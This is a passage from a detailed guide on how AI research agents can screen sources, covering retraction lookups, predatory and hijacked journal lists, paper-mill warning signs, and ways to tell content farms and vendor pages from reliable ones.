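Both samples in these tests came from Retraction Watch, which is also where OpenAlex gets its flags, so the tests measured how well OpenAlex copies that database. They couldn't detect a retraction that Retraction Watch had missed. Gracia's sample also left out the most recent retractions, which are the most likely to be flagged late. Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's cofounder, avoids calling the database comprehensive. He told MIT Technology Review that a complete one would take more resources than anyone has, because people have to do the work by hand to get it right.

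In December 2024, Sebo and Sebo searched Retraction Watch, PubMed and Web of Science, a commercial index, for retractions from 131 high-impact medical journals. The three databases together listed 878 retracted publications, but none had all of them. Retraction Watch had 815 (92.8%), PubMed 758 (86.3%) and Web of Science 734 (83.6%).

If OpenAlex flags 98.7% of the retractions that Retraction Watch lists, it would flag about 92% of the retractions in these journals (0.987 × 0.928 = 0.916). The true share is probably lower, because the total of 878 leaves out any retraction that all three databases missed.

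The gaps vary by field. In obstetrics and gynaecology, PubMed recorded 83% of the retractions and Retraction Watch 75%, but in radiology PubMed recorded only 52%, against 85% for Retraction Watch. Of the 63 publications missing from Retraction Watch, 24 were guidelines from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and 21 were research articles. An agent that answers medical questions so has good reason to query both databases.

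Crossref's live records include retractions reported by publishers as well as those listed by Retraction Watch. Tesseract Academy counted 80,705 papers marked as retracted by at least one of these sources. Of these, 58,449 were in both, 1,798 were only in Retraction Watch and 20,458 were only in publishers' reports to Crossref. Some publishers' labels may be wrong, but an agent that downloads only Retraction Watch's file will miss every genuine retraction in that last group.

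*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared 11 databases, with a combined list of 85,392 items, and found low agreement between them, even when it counted only the publications that each database covers.

False alarms are less of a worry, since only two of the 99 entries that Sebo and Sebo sampled from the three databases in their study were not retracted papers. A hit in any database is therefore enough reason to read the retraction notice. Finding no entry in any of them makes it less likely that the paper has been retracted but does not rule it out.

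### What a lookup misses

A retraction applies to the journal's version of a paper, but an agent may have read a preprint (a version shared before peer review) or a copy on another website. It should still look up the published version's DOI. Preprint servers also withdraw papers, so Sofi-Mahmudi's package has a separate check for arXiv and bioRxiv.

A PDF that a user uploads bypasses any filter on the agent's search results. Tay suggests that the system extract the DOI from the file, look it up and warn the user if the paper has been retracted, even if the PDF isn't marked as such.

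An agent can also miss retractions because labels are inconsistent. NLM classes the retraction of a single graph or table as an erratum, so a search for "Retracted Publication" won't find it. Tesseract Academy found 34 labels in a Crossref field that should allow only 12, though only 365 of about 475,000 records had a label outside the permitted list. One of these labels, "retration", is on an Elsevier paper whose title begins with "RETRACTED", so an agent can catch some of these cases by also checking the title.

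Expressions of concern are harder to find than retractions. Crossref warns that Retraction Watch's coverage of them is less complete, and OpenAlex's yes/no retraction field isn't meant to include them. In PubMed, the agent can look for the phrase "Expression of concern in" on the paper's record. For papers outside medicine, it should also check the publisher's page.

A paper that warrants retraction will still pass a lookup if its publisher has chosen not to retract it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found that publishers' practices differed on every measure. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high" and keeps removed works in an archive that outsiders can't inspect. Finding no retraction for an ACM paper is therefore weaker evidence that the paper is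 reliable than finding none for a paper from a publisher that retracts more readily.

Reviews are the most difficult case, because a review can rely on a paper that its journal later retracts, and the review's own record may not show this. Kataoka and colleagues, cited by Sebo and Sebo, identified 525 systematic reviews and 62 clinical guidelines that cited retracted articles. (A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by a stated method.) An agent therefore has to look up each study that the review includes.

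It then has to work out how much the review's conclusion depends on the retracted study. Suppose that a review combines three trials of zinc for broken wrists. The retracted trial found healing nine days sooner and has a weight of 0.5 in the average. The others found benefits of one day and zero days, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2. The combined benefit is:

0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 days

Without the retracted trial, it is:

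(0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 days

Almost all of the apparent benefit came from the retracted trial, so the agent shouldn't cite the review's original conclusion. If the trial's weight had been very small, the conclusion might still have held. An agent that lacks the figures for this calculation can at least tell the reader that the review includes a retracted trial. It is also a warning sign about the review if it cited the trial after the retraction without mentioning it.

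### Dropping, flagging or discussing the paper

If the agent finds that a paper has been retracted, it can drop the paper, cite it with a warning or discuss the retraction as part of the evidence. The choice depends on why the journal retracted the paper and what the user wants to know.

An agent should drop a retracted paper by default when the paper's data is unreliable and the user has asked about a subject rather than about that paper. Tay recommends filtering out retracted works at the search stage, as Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant do. If the agent drops a paper after it has started writing, it has to remove any claim that rested on that paper alone. Otherwise the report will contain a claim with no source for readers to check. The agent should keep a log of dropped papers for auditors.

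The same default applies when a notice gives no reason. Seven of the 35 retractions that Sebo and Sebo examined gave none, and all seven came from one journal. The data in those papers may be fine, but the agent has no basis for assuming so.

Some retracted papers contain sound data. Gracia matched about 12,650 retracted papers to an AI training collection. The retraction notices cited plagiarism for 11% of them and duplicate publication for 10%. A notice can give several reasons, so some of these papers had other problems too.

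When duplication is the only problem, the agent can cite the version that has not been retracted, and it should count the two papers as one study. When an author has copied someone else's work, the agent should cite the original. If there is no better version to cite and the retraction notice raises no doubt about the data, the agent can reasonably cite the retracted paper with a warning. The warning should give the reason, for example "retracted in 2021 over a copyright dispute", because "retracted" alone would make readers suspect the results.

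Journals sometimes retract a paper because of errors and publish a corrected version. PubMed links the retracted paper to the corrected one with the phrase "Retracted and republished in". The *New England Journal of Medicine* did this in 2018 with PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. An agent should cite the corrected version, and its retraction filter must not discard that version just because its title matches a retracted paper's.

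The agent should also give a warning when a journal has issued an expression of concern about a paper. It can mention the paper, but it shouldn't base a conclusion on it alone while the journal's doubts remain unresolved.

The agent should discuss the retraction if the user asks about the paper or has probably met its claim elsewhere. Someone who has read that zinc heals wrists nine days sooner may think the agent overlooked the trial if the answer doesn't mention it. Explaining the retraction corrects the claim and shows why the trial is missing from the evidence. The agent should also discuss the retraction if the report cites a review whose conclusion depends on the retracted paper.

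### A worked example

Suppose a parent asks an agent whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. The agent finds a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, "Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children".

A title search leads to the DOI 10.1016/S0140-6736(97)11096-0. The brackets are part of the DOI, so software that cuts it off at the first bracket would look up the wrong DOI and might report no retraction.

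The databases list the paper as retracted. Tesseract Academy gives the date as February 2010 and the reason as falsification of data. According to its own notice, *The Lancet* retracted the paper because two statements had proved false: that doctors had referred the children consecutively, and that a local ethics committee had approved the investigations. The agent should record the notice's reason, since a database's category can overstate what the journal found.

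False statements about how the children entered the study undermine its findings, so the agent can't use the paper as evidence. But the parent has very likely met the claim, and the paper still circulates. Tesseract Academy counted 1,171 citations of it from after the retraction. The agent should therefore discuss the paper, with wording such as:

"The idea that the MMR vaccine causes autism became widely known through a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children. The journal retracted the paper in February 2010 because it contained false statements about how the children were referred and about ethics approval. This answer does not rely on that paper."

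The agent then answers the question from other studies, looks up each one, and checks the whole list again before delivering the answer. If the parent had only asked how many doses a child needs, the agent could have left out the Wakefield paper.

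## How to screen for predatory journals and paper-mill work

If the journal had never retracted the zinc trial, each of these lookups would have found nothing wrong, even though the investigators couldn't produce the patients' records. Journals retract few papers, and slowly. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 that had not been retracted by the end of January 2024. By late October 2026, journals had retracted 4,323 of them, or 0.041%. Retractions of paper-mill work rose from 246 papers in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023, so thousands of mill papers had probably circulated for some time without a warning.

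An agent can also check the journal that published a paper and look for signs of paper-mill work in the paper itself. It can easily run both checks on every reference, but both produce many errors.

### Lists of suspect and approved journals

Beall's List is the best-known list of suspect journals. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, coined the term "predatory" journal and kept the list on his own for years. He later took it down, but volunteers keep an archived copy. *Problems and challenges of predatory journals*, a 2018 review, calls the list valuable despite its shortcomings and adds that no list is both up to date and perfect.

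The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) lists journals that have passed a review. More than 100 volunteers from nearly 50 countries check each journal against published criteria, such as whether it describes its peer review in detail. Scopus, a commercial index owned by Elsevier, also selects its journals. Unlike the DOAJ, it includes subscription journals.

| List | What it contains | Main gaps |
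|---|---|---|
| Beall's List | About 2,900 suspect publishers and journals | No longer updated, so newer journals are missing |
| DOAJ | More than 22,000 approved open-access journals | No subscription journals; reviews are slow |
| Scopus | Journals selected for a commercial index | Limited regional coverage; some fake copies of journals have got in |
| Hijacked Journal Checker | More than 450 websites that impersonate real journals | New copies appear faster than anyone can list them |

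The choice of journal list can greatly change how many suspect publications a screening finds. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* reports yearly screenings of a Flemish database of work in the social sciences and humanities. Using Beall's lists, the screeners found 501 publications from 2006–2015 in suspect journals. A year later they switched to a commercial list, Cabell's, and found 91 from 2007–2016. The two periods have nine years in common, so most of the drop probably comes from the change of list.

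A hijacked journal is a website that copies a real journal's identity to collect fees from authors. The first entry in Retraction Watch's *Hijacked Journal Checker* (2022), a copy of *Academy of Management Annals*, has the same title as the real journal and the same ISSN, the eight-digit number that identifies a periodical. An agent that looks up either one in the other lists will find a respectable journal and miss the copy. Only the web address differs, so the agent has to compare the address of the page it read with the address in the checker.

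The Hijacked Journal Checker had more than 450 entries at Retraction Watch's latest count. Anna Abalkina, who maintains it, told Retraction Watch that she adds 70 to 80 a year. For a site that isn't on the list, she suggests checking the domain's registration date and whether the owner registered it anonymously. Genuine DOIs always start with 10, but some hijackers print codes that start with 16 or 20. The papers' subjects also often don't fit the journal's title. Papers from hijacked journals reach databases that agents may search, and Abalkina cites a study that found 67 of these journals had contaminated the Scopus records of the journals they imitated.

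Looking a journal up is more reliable than asking a language model whether it is genuine. Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025), in *Benchmarking AI chatbots*, tested seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 31 hijacked medical journals and their genuine counterparts. The chatbots could explain what a hijacked journal is but couldn't reliably identify either kind. Even Copilot, which did best, made errors. Newer models may do better, especially if they search the web, but looking a journal up in the checker is free.

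### How Aletheia-Probe combines its sources

Checking 300 journals against several lists by hand takes many hours. *Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026) describes a free program that does this automatically. The program downloads the lists and converts journal names and ISSNs to a standard form, so that "J. Comput. Sci." matches "Journal of Computer Science". It then queries all its sources at once.

The program gives most weight to lists compiled by people, including Beall's List, the DOAJ, Scopus and a list from Algeria's higher education ministry. If a journal is on none of them, the program relies on patterns in data from OpenAlex and Crossref. Publishing more than 1,000 papers a year or averaging fewer than 0.5 citations per paper counts against a journal, while complete records, with abstracts and reference lists, count in its favour. These patterns get less weight because they are only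 suggestive. *PLoS ONE*, for example, is legitimate but publishes far more than 1,000 papers a year.

The program returns a verdict, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a line for each source. The score rises when sources agree and falls when they conflict. If there is too little evidence, the program returns "UNKNOWN".

Florath's example of a conflict is the *Asian Journal of Chemistry*. Beall's List, the Algerian list and a community site called PredatoryJournals.org all class it as predatory, each with a confidence of 0.95. Scopus classes it as legitimate, also at 0.95, and the OpenAlex patterns agree at 0.55. The program's verdict is "predatory" with a confidence of 0.57, a warning that the sources disagree and advice to use caution. (The warning mentions three legitimate sources, but the output shows only two.)

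An agent that kept only the verdict would lose the most useful finding, that a selective index accepts the journal. The 0.57 should not be read as a 57% chance that the journal is predatory, because Florath has not yet published a validation and nobody knows how often verdicts at that level are right. The three lists may not be three separate judgements either, since a later list may have taken entries from Beall's.

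The program may also confuse journals with similar names. It reports that the DOAJ approves of *Nature*, with a confidence of 0.70, although *Nature* is a subscription journal and the DOAJ doesn't list those. The verdict on *Nature* is still right, but the same mistake could give an obscure journal another journal's good reputation. A builder can reduce the risk by matching on the ISSN first.

### A classifier for journals that nobody has reviewed

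Most lists cover only journals that someone has already examined. To screen the rest, Daniel Acuña of the University of Colorado Boulder and colleagues built a classifier, published in *Science Advances* in August 2025. They trained it on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 that it had removed for questionable practices, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*. The classifier uses a journal's website, editorial board and publication data. Questionable journals tended to publish unusually many articles, by authors who listed many affiliations and often cited themselves.

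The team then ran it on 15,191 open-access journals, with these estimated results:

| | Questionable | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,092 | 345 | 1,437 |
| Not flagged | about 1,780 | about 11,974 | 13,754 |

About 24% of the classifier's flags were wrong (345 of 1,437), and it missed about 62% of the questionable journals (1,780 of 2,872). A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a journal is sound. About 19% of all the journals screened were questionable, compared with about 13% of those that passed.

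The counts are less exact than they look. University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025) reports that human experts reviewed only a subset of the flagged journals. Enssib's *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle aider à détecter les revues aux pratiques discutables* notes that the team could set the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more questionable journals. Acuña, who founded a company that sells research-integrity tools, says people should make the final decision about a journal.

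Signs on a journal's website are also becoming less useful. An earlier classifier, described in *An open automation system for predatory journal detection* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), looked for telltale words and phrases on the sites of suspect journals. Clumsy English and crude design used to give many such journals away, but *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* (2026) argues that these signs are no longer reliable, because generative AI can quickly produce a polished site with convincing policy documents. Publication data will be harder to fake. Jennifer Byrne, who studies research integrity at the University of Sydney, says in Lius's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* that a tool that combines many features may also be harder to game.

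### How often AI tools cite predatory journals

Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how often AI research tools cite predatory journals. The closest evidence is the study of Asta by Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, who recorded which venues the tool cited but did not check whether any were predatory.

In one test, Asta answered ten questions about research evaluation twice, giving 262 references in the first round and 273 in the second. About 30% of them came from three well-known venues, *Scientometrics*, *PLoS ONE* and the preprint server arXiv, but the questions covered one small field with a few dominant journals. 23 references in the first round and 19 in the second had no venue listed, so a journal check based on Asta's records would have skipped them.

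The researchers also analysed the tool's public log of about 2.1 million cited publications from all fields. ArXiv had the most, with 53,903, followed by *PLoS ONE*, *Scientific Reports* and *Sustainability*. The 26 venues in their ranking account for about 307,000 publications, or 15% of the total. A small predatory journal would be in the other 85%, which the ranking doesn't show.

Other comparisons don't assess article quality. For *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) had 13 librarians check whether the articles that six AI tools recommended were real and relevant. The paper calls article quality "obviously a critical component" but puts it outside the project's scope.

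Counting the questionable journals an agent cites would be hard to automate, because even a fairly accurate classifier gives misleading totals when such journals are rare. Suppose an agent cites 1,000 journals, of which 20 are questionable. At its error rates, the *Science Advances* classifier would flag about eight of those 20 and about 27 of the 980 legitimate ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Anyone who wants a reliable figure will have to check the flagged journals by hand, along with a sample of the others.

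### References that don't exist and phrases that don't fit

Checking the journal won't expose a paper-mill article in a respectable journal, so an agent has to examine the paper itself. Byrne told Lius that she worries more about problematic journals that look fine and belong to reputable publishers than about the obviously bad ones.

An agent can start with the reference list by looking up each DOI and searching by title for any reference that lacks one. If several references can't be found, the authors may have had a chatbot write the list and never opened the papers. In tests from August and September 2024, Ettien and colleagues couldn't find 81% of the distinct articles that ChatGPT recommended, or 40% of Claude's. OpenEvidence, a medical search product, was the only tool that invented none. Those models are now old, but papers written with them are still in the literature.

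A reference may be real even if a lookup fails to find it. Databases miss many books, reports and articles in languages other than English, and honest authors get years and volume numbers wrong. Ettien and colleagues counted a reference as real if it mostly matched an existing source, and an agent should do the same. An invented reference shows that nobody checked that part of the paper, but it doesn't show that the paper came from a mill, since a hurried author with real data might also trust a chatbot's references.

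Another sign is odd wording that researchers call "tortured phrases". Some mills ran copied text through software that swaps words for synonyms to get past plagiarism checks, which turned "breast cancer" into "bosom peril" and "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". An agent can search a paper for known tortured phrases. One may be a translation problem, but several in the same paper are hard to explain innocently. An agent can also compare the papers it has collected on a topic for traces of a mill's template, such as sentences that are identical except for the name of a gene or disease.

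Paper mills can adapt to both checks. A language model can paraphrase copied text without producing tortured phrases, so their absence is weak evidence that a recent paper is genuine. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) warns that mills can adapt to detectors in this way and that detectors also flag sound trials. It concludes that their signals "must never function as automated verdicts".

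### Papers that cite retracted work

Paper-mill papers often cite each other, so a retracted paper in a reference list may be a warning about the paper that cites it. The Feet of Clay Detector searches for papers that cite retracted work, and its author has posted comments on more than 1,700 of them. Mohasel Arjomandi's study appears to be the first to report how often journals later retract the papers the tool flags.

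Mohasel Arjomandi tested the signal as a screening tool would use it. The study counted each paper's references to work retracted by January 2024 and then, without updating those counts, tracked which papers were retracted over the next 33 months.

| Retracted papers in the reference list | Later retracted, all papers | Later retracted, reviews excluded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
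| 2 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 0.76% | 2.27% |

The rate for all papers stops rising because of reviews, which have long reference lists, sometimes discuss retracted work on purpose, and are almost never retracted themselves. Reviews make up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references. Mohasel Arjomandi decided to exclude them only after seeing the outcomes, and the 2.27% rate comes from only 10 of 441 papers (95% confidence interval 1.24% to 4.12%). The exact figure is therefore uncertain, though the steady rise is convincing.

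Across all journals, papers that cited retracted work had almost nine times the risk of a later retraction. Part of this effect comes from the journals, because when a journal retracts a whole special issue, many of the papers in it will have cited each other. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had about three times the odds of a later retraction, so the reference list adds information beyond the journal's name.

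A journal's past retraction rate predicts future retractions better at some times than at others. Mohasel Arjomandi also ranked papers by this rate. When the ranking used data up to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, journals later retracted 68 of the 1,000 highest-ranked papers. When it used data up to four months later, they retracted one of the top 1,000.

### Why a strong signal is a poor reason to reject one paper

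Having five or more retracted references is a weak reason to discard a paper, because few such papers are later retracted. Journals retracted 10 of the 441 papers in that group (2.27%). That is about 63 times the rate for papers with no retracted references (0.036%), but it is still low.

A stricter filter, which rejects every paper that cites any retracted work, does worse. It would have removed 218,561 papers, of which journals later retracted 683, or about one in 320. It would also have missed the other 3,640 later retractions, 84% of the total, because those papers cited no retracted work.

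Mohasel Arjomandi accepts that most bad papers are never retracted, and so treats the retraction figures as a lower limit on the share of problem papers. If, for every paper in the top group that a journal retracted, nine others were just as bad, about 23% of the group would be unreliable. That is worrying, but more than three-quarters would still be sound. The number of bad papers would have to be about 22 times the number of retractions before a rejected paper was more likely to be bad than good.

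At 23%, though, an agent would be unwise to rest a conclusion on such a paper alone, and it makes sense to examine the paper more closely. The agent can check how the paper uses the retracted work, since a passing mention in the introduction matters less than a method or dataset that the whole study depends on. It can also check whether the citation came before or after the retraction, and whether the paper has other warning signs. If ten other trials address the question, leaving this one out loses little evidence. If it is the only trial, the agent should report it along with the specific concern, so that the reader knows the evidence exists and why it is weak.

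### New, regional and non-English journals

Critics usually object that journal lists penalise journals for being new, local or published in a language other than English. Florath concedes much of this. The DOAJ, Beall's List and Scopus focus on English-language and Western publishing, so the program will return "UNKNOWN" more often for legitimate journals from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. The program also covers the humanities and social sciences less well than medicine and physics.

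Pattern checks can make the bias worse. A journal in its first year will have few citations per paper because nobody has had time to cite it. In a small national field, authors may cite themselves often because few other people work on the subject. The tools above treat both patterns as warning signs. Byrne notes that some researchers can't afford the fees of mainstream journals, so good papers end up in questionable ones.

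Defenders of the lists reply that the criteria concern conduct. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, written for family doctors in Malaysia, says that deceptive conduct makes a journal predatory, wherever it is based. Readers of regional journals also need protection, because hijackers often target niche and local-language titles. Institutions can add their own lists to Aletheia-Probe, which already includes a list from Algeria.

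These replies justify having lists, but not treating an unlisted journal as a bad one. Florath says an "UNKNOWN" for a journal in Portuguese, Arabic or Indonesian probably reflects a gap in the data. This warning helps only if the agent acts on it. An agent that prefers papers from Scopus journals whenever it has a choice will leave regional research out of its reports, even if it never calls a journal predatory. For a question about dengue control in Indonesia, for example, it could miss the most relevant studies.

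An agent should record "listed as suspect", "approved" and "not listed" as separate results, and count only the first against a paper. When a journal isn't listed, the agent can check whether its editors exist and its DOIs work, then judge the paper on its methods.

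## How to recognise content farms and marketing pages

Most web pages have no DOI or ISSN to look up, so an agent has to work out who is behind a page and what they want from the reader. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that human testers had seen early versions of its research agent consistently choose content farms over more authoritative sources that ranked lower in search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

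The preference arises because content farms write their titles and snippets to match what people type into a search box, while a PDF on a university server may show up with little more than a file name.

Anthropic added rules about source quality to the agent's prompts, which "helped resolve this issue". It gave no figures for how often the agent chose content farms before or after the change. The team's first test set had about 20 queries, which can reveal a large improvement but would probably miss a fault that remained in one answer out of fifty.

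### The rules in Anthropic's prompts

Anthropic published example prompts from its multi-agent research system. ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, reproduces them in English below a Chinese translation of the company's post. In these prompts, the lead agent has to tell each subagent what counts as a high-quality source for the task and list any unreliable sources to avoid.

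In Anthropic's sample task on the semiconductor shortage, the subagent should begin with quarterly reports from chip makers such as TSMC and Intel, which it can find on the companies' investor pages or in the US securities regulator's database. It should also check government websites and prefer original sources to news aggregators.

Subagents also get a list of warning signs to look for in what they read, including "false authority", "pairing of passive voice with nameless sources", "general qualifiers without specifics" and "marketing language for a product". An invented example is "Magnesium spray is widely recommended by experts and can significantly speed up recovery." The experts are unnamed, and no figure supports "significantly". If a subagent notices such problems, it should report them to the lead agent along with the finding, so the warning is less likely to be lost when the findings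 are summarised.

Most of these signs are in a page's wording, so they can miss a company page that is calm and specific but leaves out everything that makes the product look bad. The subagent's rules don't require it to find out who owns a site or how the site earns money. They also forbid it to use the "evaluate_source_quality" tool, because the tool is broken, so judging a source depends on how well the model reads the page. The citation agent gets no rules about source quality.

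These prompts date from 2025, and Anthropic may have changed them since.

### How SourceBench grades web pages

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of the web pages that AI systems cite. It put 100 questions to 12 systems and collected 3,996 sources. Twenty questions came from each of five existing sets, which cover shopping, fact-checking, multi-step research, debates and forum-style questions. Eight of the systems were language models with web search, and the others were Google Search and three search tools built for AI (Exa, Tavily and Gensee).

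A language model then graded every page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, openness about who owns the site, accountability of the author, reputation of the domain, and layout. The layout measure is partly aimed at content farms, since a page buried in advertisements and pop-ups gets a low mark. The overall score gives extra weight to the content measures:

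overall = 100 × [1.5 × (relevance + accuracy + neutrality) + freshness + ownership + author + domain + layout] / 47.5

The divisor, 47.5, is the highest total a page can reach. These are the results for five of the systems:

| System | Relevance | Ownership | Author | Domain | Overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.79 | 4.43 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.33 | 4.32 | 3.99 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
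| Gensee | 4.44 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 3.88 | 4.13 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.04 | 4.03 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score and came first on six of the eight measures, but only sixth on relevance. Gensee came first on relevance but ninth for ownership, eleventh for author and eighth for domain, although its authority scores were still about 4 out of 5. A test that measured only relevance would have put Gensee first and GPT-5 in the middle of the table.

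GPT-5's sources also overlapped least with the first five pages of Google's results. Tavily, which came last, had the largest overlap, at 55%. This suggests that many good sources rank too low for a single search to find them, which fits what Anthropic's testers saw.

Jin and colleagues also connected two DeepSeek models to different search tools. The model without step-by-step reasoning scored 70.1 for its sources with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. The reasoning model scored 75.8 with Tavily. On one question about laptops, the reasoning model found that the results did not address some of the user's requirements and searched again, while the simpler model used the results it had. A weak search tool therefore does less harm if the agent checks the results.

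One reason for caution about these scores is the automated grader's accuracy. Two graduate students marked 45 pages by hand, and the team used those pages both to prepare the grader and, it seems, to measure its errors. The average error was 0.56 points for relevance, 0.54 for ownership and 0.91 for freshness, although the paper's text gives an error within 0.5 for every measure. Random errors mostly cancel out over the 330 or so pages per system, but a consistent bias would remain. For example, a grader that scored famous names too highly would favour any system that cites them.

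The second is a conflict of interest. Yiying Zhang, one of the five authors, lists an affiliation with GenseeAI, which makes Gensee. The paper reports Gensee's weakness on authority, but its choice of weights helped the product. Gensee ranks third on the weighted score and fifth on the plain average of the eight measures, though the scores around it are too close for either rank to mean much. GPT-5's lead is much larger and doesn't depend on the weights.

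### Which pages AI systems cite

Several audits have counted citations without grading the pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises one that covered five systems and 11,000 real queries, in which Wikipedia was the most-cited site. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reviews two more, one of them with over 366,000 citations. Systems from different AI companies differed in their choice of sources, but their citations were concentrated on certain sites, with a long tail of rarely cited ones. An auditor who checks only the most-cited sites will miss the content farms in the tail.

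Researchers have studied health pages most closely. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026) examined the 615 pages that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited on 11 January 2026 when given 100 common health questions and asked for links. Established institutions, a group that included hospitals, government agencies, journals and Wikipedia, accounted for 75.7% of the pages. Commercial health sites made up 12.4%, and the websites of clinics and other small practices 11.9%. The commercial group included the makers of Tylenol, Vicks and Listerine, with one citation each. The researchers didn't check whether the pages were correct.

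Many of the pages lacked the features that guides to health information recommend looking for. Of the pages, 64.7% named no author and 60.8% listed no references. A statement that a medical professional had reviewed the text appeared on 71.1% of commercial pages, 49.5% of hospital pages and only 13.4% of government pages. An agent that gave credit for such statements would tend to prefer a company's page to a government's. Jacques and colleagues suggest that commercial sites use these signals to make up for their lack of institutional standing. The reviews may be genuine, but the statement doesn't show how careful the review was.

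Nor does "commercial" always mean unreliable. The same group includes the MSD Manuals, a long-established medical reference published by the drug company Merck.

For questions about what to buy, the sources cited depend heavily on the system. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations between June and September 2026. Most of the questions were about home internet in the United States. On these, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. The researchers tested small models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, and covered only two markets, so the percentages may not carry over to a full research agent.

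ChatGPT's searches often returned product lists, comparisons and Reddit threads, but it seldom cited them. Compared with other pages at the same search rank, lists had about half the odds of being cited, and comparisons and Reddit threads had about a third. Replacing a list with a provider's own website is hardly an improvement, though, when the question is which provider is best.

Other studies seem to contradict these figures. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) asked AI search to rank consumer products, and third-party reviews made up 92.1% of sources in one US comparison. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) analysed 149,912 citations and found that 75.2% went to the commercial websites of businesses other than the brand under study. "Best X" lists accounted for 35.7% of the citations to articles and similar content.

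The studies put different questions to different models, and they define "third party" differently. In the 2025 study it means independent coverage, while in the 2026 study it includes rival companies, so a page counted as third-party there may still belong to someone with a product to sell.

Agents also use weak pages when answering academic questions. Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, asked OpenAI's and Google's deep research tools to survey research on language technology for Ethiopian, Nigerian and Kenyan languages. Both tools tended to include Facebook and Reddit links and relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original studies. The evidence is thin because the researchers rated only a few reports, and did so themselves by comparing them with published surveys, one of which had Tonja as lead author. A social media link can be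 appropriate, since a researcher may announce a new dataset in a post, but a post is poor evidence for what a published study found.

### Five questions to ask about a page

An agent can check a page by finding out who publishes it, what the publisher sells, who wrote the page, what it cites and whether the primary source can be opened. The first two checks take a minute and are worth doing for every page the report cites. The others matter most when a conclusion depends on the page.

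The publisher's name is usually in the footer, the "about" page or the terms of use. The agent should search for that name elsewhere, because a site's description of itself is easy to invent. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, describes a case where this would have helped. In response to a leading prompt, Claude repeated a false claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the river Tisza to Hungary. It cited Slovakia News-Pravda, which sounds like a local newspaper but belongs to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. It also linked to an article by the Russian state-funded outlet RT, but the article didn't contain the figure. If the agent can't identify the publisher, it should record "unknown" and look for another source.

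A page with no products on it may still earn money from advertisements, from commission on purchases made through its links, or from passing readers' contact details to companies. The agent has to ask which claims this income could affect. A broadband company is the best source for its own prices but a poor one for whether its service is faster than a rival's. The same reasoning explains why Anthropic's sample task could send a subagent to chip makers' financial reports. Companies have to file these with a regulator and face penalties for false statements.

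A named author makes a page more credible if the agent can confirm elsewhere that the person exists and has experience in the subject. A missing name means little by itself, since most of the health pages in the audit by Jacques and colleagues had no named author, and many of those pages came from hospitals and governments. A missing name matters more on an unknown site, because no person or institution is answerable for the text.

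A page's links show where its claims come from. On a content farm, the links are often missing or lead to other articles on the same site. The agent should follow the links for the one or two claims it wants to use, because a long reference list doesn't help if those claims have no reference.

Finally, the agent should try to open the primary source. If it succeeds, it can cite that document and drop the page that led to it. It may fail because the document is behind a paywall or the site blocks AI crawlers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a comparison of Google Search with two of Google's AI products, found that AI search was significantly less likely than ordinary search to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler. An agent that can't open the primary source can look for an abstract or an official summary. If it finds neither, it should name the page it read in its report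 and note that the original was unavailable.

A page's date is useful for prices, laws and software, but it is a poor guide to quality. In SourceBench, freshness was almost uncorrelated with any other measure. Layout can also mislead. Pages for shopping questions had high factual accuracy but the worst layout scores, mainly because shops and review sites carry many advertisements.

### A vendor's "best products" list

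Suppose the manager of a physiotherapy clinic asks an agent which appointment-booking software to buy, and the first search result is a page called "The 10 best booking systems for physiotherapists in 2026". It has a comparison table, short factual descriptions and no exaggerated language, so it would pass most of the wording checks in Anthropic's prompts.

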